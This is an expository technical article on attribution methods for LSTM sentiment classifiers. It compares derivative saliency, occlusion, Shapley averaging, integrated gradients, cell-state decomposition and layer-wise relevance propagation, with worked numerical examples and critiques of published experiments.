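$$\left.\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t}\right|_{\text{cell path}} = \big(u \odot o_T \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_T) \odot f_T \odot \cdots \odot f_{t+1}\big)^\top \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t}$$

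If the forget gate is 0.9 at every step, the product of the gates is 0.04 after 30 steps. At 0.99, the product is 0.74 after 30 steps and 0.13 after 200. If the gate is saturated at 1, the product stays at 1. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) describes this limit, in which the derivative passes through the LSTM unhindered if the hidden state contributes nothing. A forget gate saturated near 1 has a derivative close to zero with respect to the word that set it, but it preserves the derivatives of the words before it.

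When the forget gates shrink the derivative, they shrink the word's contribution by the same factor, because the same product of gate values multiplies the word's term in Murdoch and Szlam's formula for the final cell. A derivative that fades along this path therefore correctly reflects the network's forgetting of the word.

The other paths, through $\Psi_k$ and $\Omega_k$, are harder to predict. Kanuparthi and colleagues note that their products grow with powers of the recurrent weights, so large weights can make them outweigh the cell path. To test which path matters over long delays, they trained LSTMs to read ten symbols, wait 100 steps, and reproduce the symbols. Most runs reached about 100% accuracy, usually within about 150 passes through the training data. When they randomly blocked derivatives along the cell path during training, the network had not converged after 500 passes. The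 experiment tested learning rather than word scores, but it shows that useful derivatives can cross 100 steps of an LSTM and that the cell path is important for carrying them.

### A factor too many at every step

Ismail and colleagues reached a much bleaker conclusion for LSTMs. They wrote the derivative as a product of $\partial h_k/\partial h_{k-1}$ over the steps, dropped every term that contains a recurrent weight on the assumption that the largest eigenvalue is below 1, and were left with

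$$\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}} \approx o_k \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_k) \odot f_k$$

This version wrongly shrinks the derivative by the output gate and the tanh slope at every step, because its last factor treats the forget gate as the derivative of $c_k$ with respect to $h_{k-1}$. The forget gate is the derivative with respect to $c_{k-1}$. Converting it requires multiplying by $\partial c_{k-1}/\partial h_{k-1}$, which along this route is 1 divided by $o_{k-1} \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_{k-1})$. This factor cancels the output gate and tanh slope of the previous step, so only those of the last step remain, which gives the cell-path formula above.

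The table shows a very large difference between the two versions for a word 30 steps before the end, with the gates and the cell held constant. The last two columns give the number that multiplies the word's effect on its own cell.

| Output gate | Cell value | Forget gate | Gate and slope applied once | Gate and slope applied at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.008 |
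| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.017 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

In the second row, the paper's formula understates the surviving derivative by a factor of more than a trillion. It also predicts exponential decay when every forget gate is fully open, although the cell path then loses nothing. Ismail and colleagues are right that the forget gate controls how much of the derivative survives, and the corrected formula makes this even clearer. But the mathematics doesn't show that an LSTM must lose the derivatives of its early inputs. The loss depends on the gates and weights the network has learned, so it has to be measured.

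In the peer reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer couldn't tell from the derivation's equation which terms vanish and why, while another called the theory technically sound.

### Boxes, digits and brain scans

For their main experiment, Ismail and colleagues generated series of random noise with 100 time steps and 100 features each. In each series they chose a "box", a set of features over a stretch of steps, and added 1 to its values for the positive class or subtracted 1 for the negative class. The box covered the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. After training a network, they took the absolute derivative for every feature at every step and measured how much these derivatives overlapped with the absolute values of the input. They calculated the overlap by taking the smaller and the larger of the two values at each entry, then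 dividing the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones.

Each cell of the table gives the accuracy, then the overlap. Guessing would score 50%.

| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
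| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

The paper illustrates the problem with an early box, where the derivatives of the plain LSTM highlight only the last few steps. But this LSTM was barely better than guessing. It had not learned to use the box, so a map that leaves the box blank describes it fairly. The same goes for three further tests, in which the box moved from sample to sample or there were three boxes at once, since the plain LSTM scored between 49% and 52% on all of them. (The bidirectional LSTM's failure on early boxes is odd, because half of it reads the series backwards and meets the early box last. One possible reason is that the classifier took its input only from the final step, where the backward half has read almost nothing.)

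For the middle box, however, the LSTM reached 98.6% accuracy, so it carried information about the box across 30 steps of pure noise. Yet the derivative ranked noise above the features that determined the class. The overlap was zero to three decimal places, and a map in the supplement again shows importance only in the last few steps.

Even this case doesn't isolate vanishing over time, partly because the overlap depends on scale. A map that ranked every feature perfectly, but with values a thousand times smaller than the input, would have an overlap of 0.001. The results with max pooling show why this matters. Max pooling passes on each hidden unit's largest value over all the steps, so the derivative can reach an early step without a long product of Jacobians. Accuracy was near 100% and overlap was near zero in all three positions, including the late box, so distance from the end can't explain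 the pattern.

The second measure has a similar weakness. It is the normalised distance from an ideal map with 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere, so a blank map scores exactly 1. The plain LSTM scored between 0.985 and 1.006. The best network in the table scored between 0.891 and 0.914, only about a tenth better than a blank map. One NeurIPS reviewer questioned the rationale for both measures.

The experiment on handwritten digits is harder to interpret. The researchers fed images of the digits 1, 6 and 7 to an LSTM one row at a time, from top to bottom, for 28 steps. The derivatives faded towards the top of the image, even for 7, whose distinctive stroke is at the top. They report training the network to convergence but give no accuracy, so readers cannot check whether the network relied on that stroke.

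In one experiment with brain scans, an LSTM had to tell whether a person was gambling or doing a working-memory task from the activity of 360 brain regions. Each series had 38 steps recorded during the task, followed by 10 steps of rest. Networks trained only on the rest period performed no better than chance, so it contains little information a classifier can use. But when features were ranked by derivative, more than 70% of the top tenth came from those 10 steps.

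Ismail and colleagues then tested the LSTM with features removed. Removing the top tenth according to its own derivatives lowered its accuracy by 2%. Removing the top tenth according to the derivatives of a different network, which had input-cell attention, lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The LSTM therefore depended more on features that its own derivatives had ranked lower. This is direct evidence that the measure failed, and it doesn't rely on the overlap score. The derivatives may still have correctly measured sensitivity, since small changes in the rest period could alter the output slightly even if that period didn't help to tell the tasks apart.

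### A remedy that changes the network

Input-cell attention gives the derivative a shortcut. At step $t$, the LSTM no longer receives $x_t$ alone. A small additional network looks at all the inputs so far, stacked in a matrix $X_t$, and assigns them weights that add up to 1:

$$A_t = \text{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

Each row of $A_t$ produces one weighted average of the inputs, and the LSTM takes these averages, $M_t$, in place of the current input. In the experiments, the researchers averaged the rows of $M_t$ to keep the input small. If the first input has a weight of 0.02 in the final average, its derivative includes a term that the forget gates don't affect, equal to 0.02 times the derivative for the last step's input, however long the series is.

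This changes the model but keeps the same saliency measure. Accuracy on early boxes rose from 53.4% to 100%, so the new map explains a network that solves a problem the old network could not. It doesn't explain why an existing LSTM classified a review as negative. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that the LSTM inside still has vanishing derivatives, and another objected that the model has become accumulative rather than sequential.

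The paper's supplement also shows that, with attention at only the last 10 steps, the derivatives lasted longer than in the plain LSTM but still vanished for earlier inputs. This is puzzling because the average at the final step includes every earlier input, so the shortcut should have reached them all. The reviewer who raised the first objection suspected that a sudden change in the kind of input had disrupted the LSTM.

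*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) keeps the LSTM's design but changes its training. The method repeatedly masks the features with the lowest derivatives and penalises the network if its output changes. When the test with early, middle and late boxes was repeated, the bias towards late steps disappeared. The paper also compares the derivative with integrated gradients on ten other synthetic datasets, using a precision score that is zero for random rankings. With ordinary training, the plain LSTM scored −0.113 for the derivative and −0.083 for integrated gradients, while an LSTM with input-cell attention scored 0.060 and 0.188. Changing the measure barely helped the plain LSTM, which suggests that the derivative was not its only problem.

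*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) reports that saliency methods fail on time series across several kinds of network, including convolutional ones, and attributes this mainly to confusion between important times and important features. Scoring each time step first, and then the features within it, improved the saliency maps substantially. This confusion should matter less for text, because a word's score already combines all the entries of its vector.

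### The same word at the same distance

The evidence from text is more limited and more mixed. Li and colleagues examined two sentences in which "hate" is the second of nine words. In "I hate the movie that I saw last night", the derivative for "hate" stood out in all three of their networks, and they concluded that none of them had vanishing gradients there. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simple recurrent network's derivatives highlighted only the second clause. The LSTM's derivatives highlighted the first clause, and the bidirectional LSTM's highlighted parts of both.

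The number of steps can't explain the difference, because seven words follow "hate" in both sentences. The Jacobians depend on the hidden states, which depend on the words that come next. A contrasting clause can move the units onto flatter parts of their activation curves, while a clause like "that I saw last night" might not.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the simple network had forgotten the first clause. It classified the whole sentence as very negative, but confidently predicted positive when given only "though the plot is interesting". The first clause therefore reversed the decision, even though its words had low derivatives. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a vanished gradient and instead blame the limits of first-order derivatives. But the result only rules out forgetting. A word can determine the output after its derivative has vanished, as in the network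 with a recurrent weight of 2, so both explanations remain possible.

Li and colleagues also trained an LSTM to read a sentence and then reproduce it word by word. Early in the output, the derivatives were largest in the matching part of the input, such as the region around "hate" when the network was about to produce "hate". By the time it reached "boring", they were largest mostly for the words it had just produced, "plot" and "is". Li and colleagues infer that the original sentence had lost influence to the preceding output. But the heat map would look the same if the derivatives had faded while the influence remained, and the researchers did not alter the original sentence to find out which had happened.

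### When a faded derivative means forgetting

Accuracy is a useful check when only early inputs distinguish the classes. If the network does no better than chance on such inputs, a blank saliency map is probably right. In experiments by Kanuparthi and colleagues, LSTMs that had learned to reproduce symbols after 100 steps were 65% accurate after 200 steps and 29% after 1,000. These networks had forgotten symbols, so low derivatives for those symbols would not be a fault of the measure.

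High accuracy shows that some early information survived, but not that each early input contributed much. The middle box spanned 40 steps, so many small contributions could have added up to the right answer. Each derivative could then be small because each input contributed little, but noise should still not rank above the box in a map of contributions.

A direct test replaces or removes the early word and keeps the later words fixed. If the output barely changes under any plausible replacement, the network has not retained the word. If the output changes substantially but the derivative is close to zero, the derivative has missed the word's contribution. Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind by removing a clause, and the result contradicted the derivative in a simple recurrent network. For LSTMs, the comparable evidence comes from brain scans. On the sentence Li and colleagues used,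 the LSTM's derivatives highlighted the clause that agreed with its output. The evidence that time alone makes derivatives misleading is therefore weaker for LSTMs on single sentences than for simple recurrent networks or long series.

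## Deleting a word or integrating along a path instead of taking one derivative

Removing an early word to find out whether the network has remembered it also produces a score for that word. *Occlusion* replaces the word's vector with zeros, while *omission* takes the word out and closes up the sentence:

$$\text{occlusion}_t = s(x_1,\dots,x_t,\dots,x_T) - s(x_1,\dots,0,\dots,x_T)$$
$$\text{omission}_t = s(x_1,\dots,x_T) - s(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x_{t+1},\dots,x_T)$$

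In a recurrent network, occluding a word and omitting it can give considerably different scores, because a zero vector still takes up a time step. In the linear network that read "dreadful film", occluding "film" changes the logit from −4 to −5, so the word scores +1. Omitting it leaves "dreadful" as the last word, with a logit of −10, so "film" scores +6. The extra 5 arises because any second word would have halved the hidden state.

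An early use of such scores for text came from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased single entries of word vectors by setting them to zero, then applied the same formula to whole words in film reviews. With $L$ for the negative log-probability of the correct label, a word's importance is the relative increase in $L$ when the word is gone, averaged over the test sentences that contain it. (The printed formula has the opposite sign to the scores in the paper.)

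Dividing by $L$ inflates a word's score when the network is confident. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.999 to 0.9, the score is about 104, but a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 scores only 0.36. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky report an average of 104 for "masterpiece" in a bidirectional LSTM, 32 in an ordinary LSTM and 3.3 in a simple recurrent network. They conclude that LSTMs are more sensitive to sentiment words, but part of the difference could come from LSTMs being more confident. Dividing by $L$ doesn't change the score's sign, which is negative when erasing the word reduces the loss. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in a negative review that called a film flat but praised one performance, so erasing the word removed 90% of the network's loss on that sentence.

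*Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016) introduced the omission score. The score for "black" in "the black dog is running" is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the final hidden states for that sentence and for "the dog is running". In a network that matched captions to pictures, nouns scored highest. This score is computed without the output and is never negative, so it can't show whether a word raises or lowers a logit. It can also miss a word's effect entirely. If removing a word halves the length of the hidden state without changing its direction, the score is zero, even though the hidden state's contribution to every logit is halved. Measuring the change in the logit, as in the formula above, avoids these problems.

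Both scores work in the flat region because they compare the output at two separate inputs and do not use the slope at the real input. This is why removing "superb" revealed its full effect both in the saturated candidate and in the network that retained the word for ten steps.

### Five words with the same effect

Deletion fails when other words can make up for the missing one. Suppose a review contains five words that each add 1 to the same cell, the forget gate stays open, and the output is the tanh of the cell. The output is 0.9999, and the derivative for each word is 0.00018. Deleting one word lowers the output by only 0.00058, because the other four still bring the cell to 4.

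| Words present | Output | Change when one of them is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7616 | 0.7616 |
| 2 | 0.9640 | 0.2024 |
| 3 | 0.9951 | 0.0310 |
| 4 | 0.9993 | 0.0043 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.0006 |

The five deletion scores are equal, as they should be for identical words, but they add up to only 0.003, out of an output of nearly 1. Now suppose "watchable" adds 0.3 to a second cell, and the output is the sum of the two tanh values. "Watchable" then scores 0.29, about 500 times as much as any of the five words, which together supply more than three quarters of the output. Saturation caused the same kind of ranking error for the derivative. Enthusiastic reviews are repetitive, so this situation is probably not rare.

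Sundararajan and colleagues point out that deletion gives features too little credit when they are alternatives and too much when they work only in combination. If the output is the product of two inputs that both equal 1, deleting either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the two scores add up to 2.

Deleting several words at once deals with redundancy directly. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. If a complaint elsewhere in the review subtracts 0.5 from the cell, the output turns negative only when all five favourable words are gone, so the search should return all five. But this method doesn't score each word separately. Testing every subset is also impractical for long texts, since even a sentence of 20 words has more than a million subsets.

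*Shapley averaging*, which comes from the economics of sharing costs, does give each word a score. It starts from an empty input, adds the words one at a time, and records how much each changes the output. A word's score is its average change over every possible order. For the five-word review, the last column of the table lists the changes from the first word added to the last. Across all orders, each word is added equally often at each position, so each scores the average of that column, 0.2, and the five scores add up to the whole output. Occlusion uses only the last row, where every other word is already present.

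### Sentences with holes

A second objection to deletion is that the altered text may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this for images, where a score can drop after pixels turn black simply because the training data contained no such pictures. Similarly, the output of a classifier trained on complete reviews may change because of the gap as well as the loss of the word, and a deletion score mixes the two effects. The problem is worse for some words than others. Deleting "black" from "the black dog is running" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "dog" leaves the odd "the black is running".

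One reply is to subtract the average disruption caused by removing an arbitrary token. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, sets the vector of the top-ranked token to zero and subtracts the average change from doing the same to 20 randomly chosen tokens. The random tokens can still differ from the top one in meaning and position, as the paper acknowledges, so removing the top token may be unusually disruptive.

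Another option is to replace the deleted word with a token the model knows from training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a special mask token that its model saw throughout training. It argues that models trained only to predict the next word have no equivalent, since they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The same is true of an LSTM classifier trained on whole sentences. Retraining the classifier with masked words would provide a better replacement, but the scores would then apply to a different network. A real word such as "adequate" could replace "superb" without retraining, but the score would then depend on how "adequate" affects the output.

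The remedies for the two problems conflict, because deleting groups of words exposes redundancy but leaves larger gaps in the sentence. Shapley averaging even requires the network's output for sentences with nearly all their words missing, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* speculates that such unfamiliar inputs could distort the scores.

### Adding up derivatives along a path

*Integrated gradients* fade in all the words together. The calculation starts from a *baseline* $x'$, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. At each point on the way it takes the derivative with respect to every word:

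$$\text{IG}_t = (x_t - x'_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. To prove this, write $\phi(\alpha) = s(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the logit at a point on the path. By the chain rule,

$$\phi'(\alpha) = \sum_t (x_t - x'_t)\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

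Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the words' scores. Integrating the left side gives $\phi(1) - \phi(0)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Therefore

$$\sum_t \text{IG}_t = s(x) - s(x')$$

For the single candidate $\tanh(ux)$, with $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0, the integral can be solved exactly:

$$\int_0^1 u\,\big(1 - \tanh^2(u\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha = \Big[\tanh(u\alpha)\Big]_0^1 = \tanh(u)$$

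This is the word's full effect, however flat the curve is at $x = 1$. In the five-word review, the cell rises from 0 to 5 along the path, and each word gets $\tanh(5)/5$, or 0.2. Integrated gradients therefore give credit to both the saturated candidate and the redundant words, even though the method uses only derivatives. Derivative saliency and gradient × input fail when the curve is flat at the one point where they take the derivative. In the Penn Treebank sentence, integrating along the whole path instead of taking the derivative at one point moved "more" from third place to first.

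As Ancona and colleagues showed, occlusion also averages derivatives, but it does so while scaling down one word and leaving the others at full strength. In the five-word review, the cell's value then moves only between 4 and 5, where the tanh is nearly flat. Integrated gradients scales down all the words together, so its path also passes through the steep part of the tanh near zero.

This difference causes a problem for *sequential integrated gradients*, a variant that *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) credits to Enguehard and colleagues. It moves one word at a time from the baseline to its real vector and holds the rest of the sentence fixed. By the fundamental theorem, the entries of that word's score add up to the change in output when the baseline vector replaces the word. With a baseline of zeros, this sum is the word's occlusion score. The variant therefore gives each of the five words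 0.00058 and loses the sum property. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) found that the variant took about ten times as long as the standard method and improved results only on very short texts, and only on one of two measures.

### How many steps the sum needs

A computer approximates the integral by adding derivatives at a limited number of points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* divides the path into $m$ steps and uses the derivative at the end of each:

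$$\text{IG}_t \approx (x_t - x'_t)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

With a single step and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients evaluates the gradient only at the real input and reduces to gradient × input. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) similarly describes the gradient method as a special case of integrated gradients. Using too few steps can therefore bring back the error that integrated gradients is meant to avoid.

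This happens in the candidate $\tanh(ux)$ when $u = 64$. Nearly all of the rise occurs in the first few hundredths of the path, and the first of 50 right endpoints, at $\alpha = 0.02$, is already past most of it. The 50 steps give a score of only 0.37, while the true score is 1. With 100 steps the result is 0.68, and getting within 5% takes about 640. Evaluating the derivative at the midpoint of each step gives 0.99 with 50 steps, so much of this error comes from where the points lie.

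The integral is much harder to approximate for the network that remembered "superb" with a recurrent weight of 2. At the baseline, each of the ten later updates doubles a small change, so the derivative there is $2^{10} = 1024$. The final state rises to its attractor almost as soon as the word begins to fade in. The exact integral gives "superb" the correct score of 0.9575, but fifty steps, an ordinary number, give only about 0.0005 with right endpoints and 0.006 with midpoints. Coming within 5% would take more than 10,000 right endpoints.

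The user can detect both failures with the sum property, by adding up the scores, running the network on $x$ and $x'$, and comparing the total with the difference between the two outputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends this check and reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference. For a translation system built from LSTMs, the researchers needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which they say is because the network is highly non-linear. The check could also test whether Poerner and colleagues' 50 steps were too few, as they suspected.

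The individual scores can be wrong even when their total is correct. If the output is $\tanh(64x_1) - \tanh(64x_2)$ and both inputs are 1, the true scores are 1 and −1. Approximating the integral with fifty right endpoints gives 0.37 and −0.37, and both pairs sum to zero. Repeating the calculation with more steps and comparing the individual scores would reveal the error.

### What a word is compared with

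The sum property holds for any baseline, so we can't use it to choose one. With $u = 4$ and $x = 1$ again, "superb" has a different correct score for each baseline: 0.999 against 0, 2.0 against −1 (the value for "dreadful"), and 0.004 against 0.75 (which might be the value for "excellent").

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline input with no signal and an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction. For text it uses all-zero word vectors, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. But an LSTM given only zeros still updates its cell through its biases, so its output needn't be zero. The scores then divide up only the difference between the prediction and that output.

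*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) expresses each score as the distance from the baseline multiplied by the derivatives accumulated along the path, so the score is zero whenever the distance is zero. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that in images, a black baseline gives no credit to black regions, even those that helped determine the class. Likewise, any entry in a word vector that matches the baseline gets no credit.

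Recent work on text uses different baselines. *AxBench* (2025) uses the vector for a single space character. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) uses the padding token, which fills short texts to a fixed length, and takes only 16 steps along the path. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses its mask token. All three study transformers, so they offer only indirect guidance for an LSTM.

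Aghababaei and colleagues compared zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average word vector as baselines for a transformer that rates how goal-directed a text is. They measured how much the output changed when they deleted the highest-scoring words and, separately, the lower-scoring ones. The mask token did slightly but consistently worse than the other three baselines on both tests. The researchers chose zeros, partly because the output for that baseline was usually closest to zero. The error in the sum of the scores levelled off at around 300 steps, but the deletion results hardly changed beyond 50. A user who only wants to rank the words may therefore need fewer steps than one who wants the scores to add up.

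Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, preferred the mask token to the padding token as a baseline. For a text of 50 tokens, the model's output was 0.08 with masks and 0.69 with padding, though for a single token both were about 1.4. Their method and models differed from those in the other paper, so the two results may not conflict. Both papers also evaluate baselines by deleting or masking words, which brings back the problems of redundancy and unnatural input.

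Averaging over many baselines makes the result less dependent on any one of them. *FRInGe* (2026) describes *expected gradients*, a method that draws baselines from a reference distribution, typically the training data. The scores are then relative to a typical text instead of an empty one, and they add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its average output for the baselines.

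Formal requirements narrow the choice of path but not of baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that have equal values and can be swapped without changing the output. Averages over several paths can also meet this requirement but may give different scores. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, while Shapley averaging gives each input half. The paper calls a preference between these results somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the proofs favouring the straight line all assume a particular class of methods.

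The straight line also runs through inputs the network never saw in training. A mask token may be familiar to a model, but a vector halfway between the mask and "superb" is not. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, show what can go wrong in a transformer. Close to the zero baseline, the derivatives were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, whatever those tokens were. The resulting scores obscured "Columbia", the word that a single derivative had identified as the reason for predicting "liberal". (They used the length of each word's vector of scores, which discards the sign and the sum property.)

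In their tests on six language models and two datasets, integrated gradients did clearly worse than gradient × input in six of the twelve combinations, about equally well in five and better in one. They used 20 integration points, which may be too few when the derivatives near the baseline are so large. *GrAInS* (2025), however, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain derivatives, both on language models and on models that also process images. The concentration on early tokens comes from the way transformers distribute attention, so an LSTM may not show it. But an LSTM's path from zero also runs through unfamiliar inputs.

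Sanyal and Ren proposed *discretized integrated gradients* to keep the path close to real words. Sinha Roy and Kundu refined the idea by placing evenly spaced points on the straight line and choosing a real word near each one. They then change any entry of that word's vector that does not lie between the baseline and the target, so most points on the finished path are still not real words. On their deletion tests, the new path beat the straight line in nearly every comparison. The median error in the sum was between 15% and 31%, compared with 30% to 110% for the earlier version, but this is still above the 5% that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats as adequate.

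## Splitting the output among the words without changing the input

Occlusion and integrated gradients get past a flat stretch of curve by running the network on inputs that nobody wrote. A decomposition needs only the pass on the real sentence and divides the resulting logit among the words. The LSTM lends itself to this, because its final cell state, in the formula that Murdoch and Szlam use, is already a sum with one term per word:

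$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t, \qquad e_t = (f_{t+1} \odot \dots \odot f_T) \odot i_t \odot g_t$$

The equation is exact and contains no slopes. A candidate saturated at 0.9993 enters the sum as 0.9993, while the derivative contains its slope, 0.0013. Both include the product of forget gates, so scores built from the sum's terms leave out the slopes of saturated units but still reflect how much the network forgets.

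The two-word text "superb film" is enough to compare the methods. The network has one hidden unit and represents each word as a single number, 4 for "superb" and 0.3 for "film". The gates depend only on their biases, so the input gate is always 0.8, the forget gate 0.9 and the output gate 0.5. The candidate is $\tanh(x_t + h_{t-1})$, and the logit is twice the last hidden state.

| Word | Candidate's input | Candidate | Cell | Hidden state |
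|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 4 | 0.9993 | 0.7995 | 0.3319 |
| film | 0.3 + 0.3319 = 0.6319 | 0.5593 | 0.7195 + 0.4475 = 1.1670 | 0.4117 |

In the last cell value, 0.7195 remains from "superb" after the forget gate, and 0.4475 was added at "film". The logit is 0.8233. Gradient × input is 0.0015 for "superb" and 0.0531 for "film", so it scores "film" 36 times higher even though "film" contributed less to the cell value.

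### From the cell to a word score

The cell still has to pass through a tanh and the output gate before it reaches the logit. Murdoch and Szlam dealt with this by adding the terms in reading order and crediting each word with the resulting change:

$$\text{score}_t = u \cdot \Big( o_T \odot \big[ \tanh(e_1 + \dots + e_t) - \tanh(e_1 + \dots + e_{t-1}) \big] \Big)$$

The scores add up to the logit, apart from the final bias, because each word's score is measured from the value the previous word left. "Superb" scores $\tanh(0.7195) = 0.6166$, and "film" scores the remaining 0.2067. The paper exponentiates these scores, which turns each one into a factor of the softmax's numerator.

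Murdoch and Szlam first tried a simpler score, based on the change from $\tanh(c_{t-1})$ to $\tanh(c_t)$ when the network reads word $t$. It ignores how later forget gates alter that change, and it produced many false positives. They compared it with the version that includes the forget gates by extracting phrases with consistently high scores and using them as rules to answer questions about films. The rules were right 74.3% of the time with the forget gates and 69.4% without them. Rules from derivative scores were right 57.4% of the time, and the LSTM itself 80.1%. This tests whether the scores pick out phrases that work across many texts, but not whether each score is right in its own sentence.

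One weakness of the formula is that its scores depend on reading order, because the first words fall on the steep part of the tanh. If five identical words each add 1 to a cell, the first scores 0.76 and the last 0.0006.

The other weakness is that each term also depends on the earlier words. In "superb film", more than half of the candidate's input at "film" came from the hidden state, which held information only from "superb". Without "superb", the network would have written 0.2331 at "film" instead of 0.4475. The cell sum still attributes the full 0.4475 to "film".

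### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP traces that part back to "superb". It starts with the logit and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that produced it. The amount a unit receives is its *relevance*, $R$. Arras and colleagues worked out the following rules for LSTMs in 2017.

1. The relevance of the chosen class's output is its logit, and the other classes get zero.
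2. Where a unit computes a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i\, w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

3. Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function such as tanh.
4. Where a gate multiplies a signal, the signal receives all the relevance and the gate none.
5. A word's score is the sum of the relevances of the entries in its vector.

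The small constant $\epsilon$, set to 0.001, prevents division by zero. The rule does not pass a bias's part of the sum on to the inputs, so the words' scores usually add up to somewhat more or less than the logit. Another version of the rule spreads the bias's part equally over the inputs, which preserves the total but credits words with something no word contributed.

For "superb film", ignoring $\epsilon$, the logit of 0.8233 passes back unchanged through the output gate and the tanh to the cell. The cell is the sum of 0.7195 from memory and 0.4475 from the new candidate, so 0.5076 of the relevance goes to the old cell and 0.3157 to the candidate. The candidate's input was 0.3 from "film" and 0.3319 from the old hidden state, so its relevance splits into 0.1499 for "film" and 0.1658 for the hidden state. Everything in the old cell and old hidden state came from "superb", so "superb" gets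 0.5076 + 0.1658 = 0.6734. The two words' scores add up to the logit, 0.8233. Setting "superb" to zero lowers the logit by 0.5944 and setting "film" to zero lowers it by 0.0721, which confirms the ranking.

Although the product depends on both factors, Arras and colleagues defend the rule for gates by arguing that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it determined how much of the signal got through. If the input gate at "film" had been 0.08 instead of 0.8, the candidate would have supplied 6% of the cell instead of 38%, and its relevance would have shrunk accordingly. This accounts for the gate's value but not for the word that set it, so a word that acts only through a gate gets no credit.

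*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) justifies the same rule with *deep Taylor decomposition*, which expands a unit's relevance around a nearby point where that relevance is zero. The gate is a sigmoid, which never reaches zero, so its product with a tanh signal is zero only where the signal is zero. The nearest such point keeps the gate's input fixed and changes only the signal's, so the signal gets all the relevance. If the signal also comes from a sigmoid, as in some modified LSTMs, no such point exists and this justification fails.

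### Tangents and secants

LRP avoids the derivative's failure because of the way rules 2 and 3 combine. Suppose a unit's output $\tanh(z)$ has relevance $\tanh(z) \cdot m$, where $m$ is whatever factor the later layers have produced. Rule 3 passes all of it to $z$. Rule 2 then gives an input that added $w x$ to $z$ the fraction $w x / z$, so its relevance is

$$\frac{w x}{z}\,\tanh(z)\, m = x \cdot w \cdot \frac{\tanh(z)}{z} \cdot m$$

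Gradient × input has the same form, with $1 - \tanh^2(z)$ in place of $\tanh(z)/z$. This replaces the slope of the *secant*, the straight line from the origin to the point on the tanh curve at $z$, with the slope of the tangent at that point.

| $z$ | Tangent slope, $1-\tanh^2(z)$ | Secant slope, $\tanh(z)/z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.00018 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.000000008 | 0.10 |

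As $z$ grows, the slope of the tangent to $\tanh$ at $z$ shrinks exponentially, while the slope of the secant from the origin, $\tanh(z)/z$, shrinks only as $1/z$. Each word's share of the output is the amount it adds to $z$ times the secant's slope. A word that supplies all of $z$ therefore gets $\tanh(z)$, the unit's whole output. When five words each add 1 to a cell, the slope is $\tanh(5)/5 \approx 0.2$, so each word gets 1 × 0.2, a fifth of the output.

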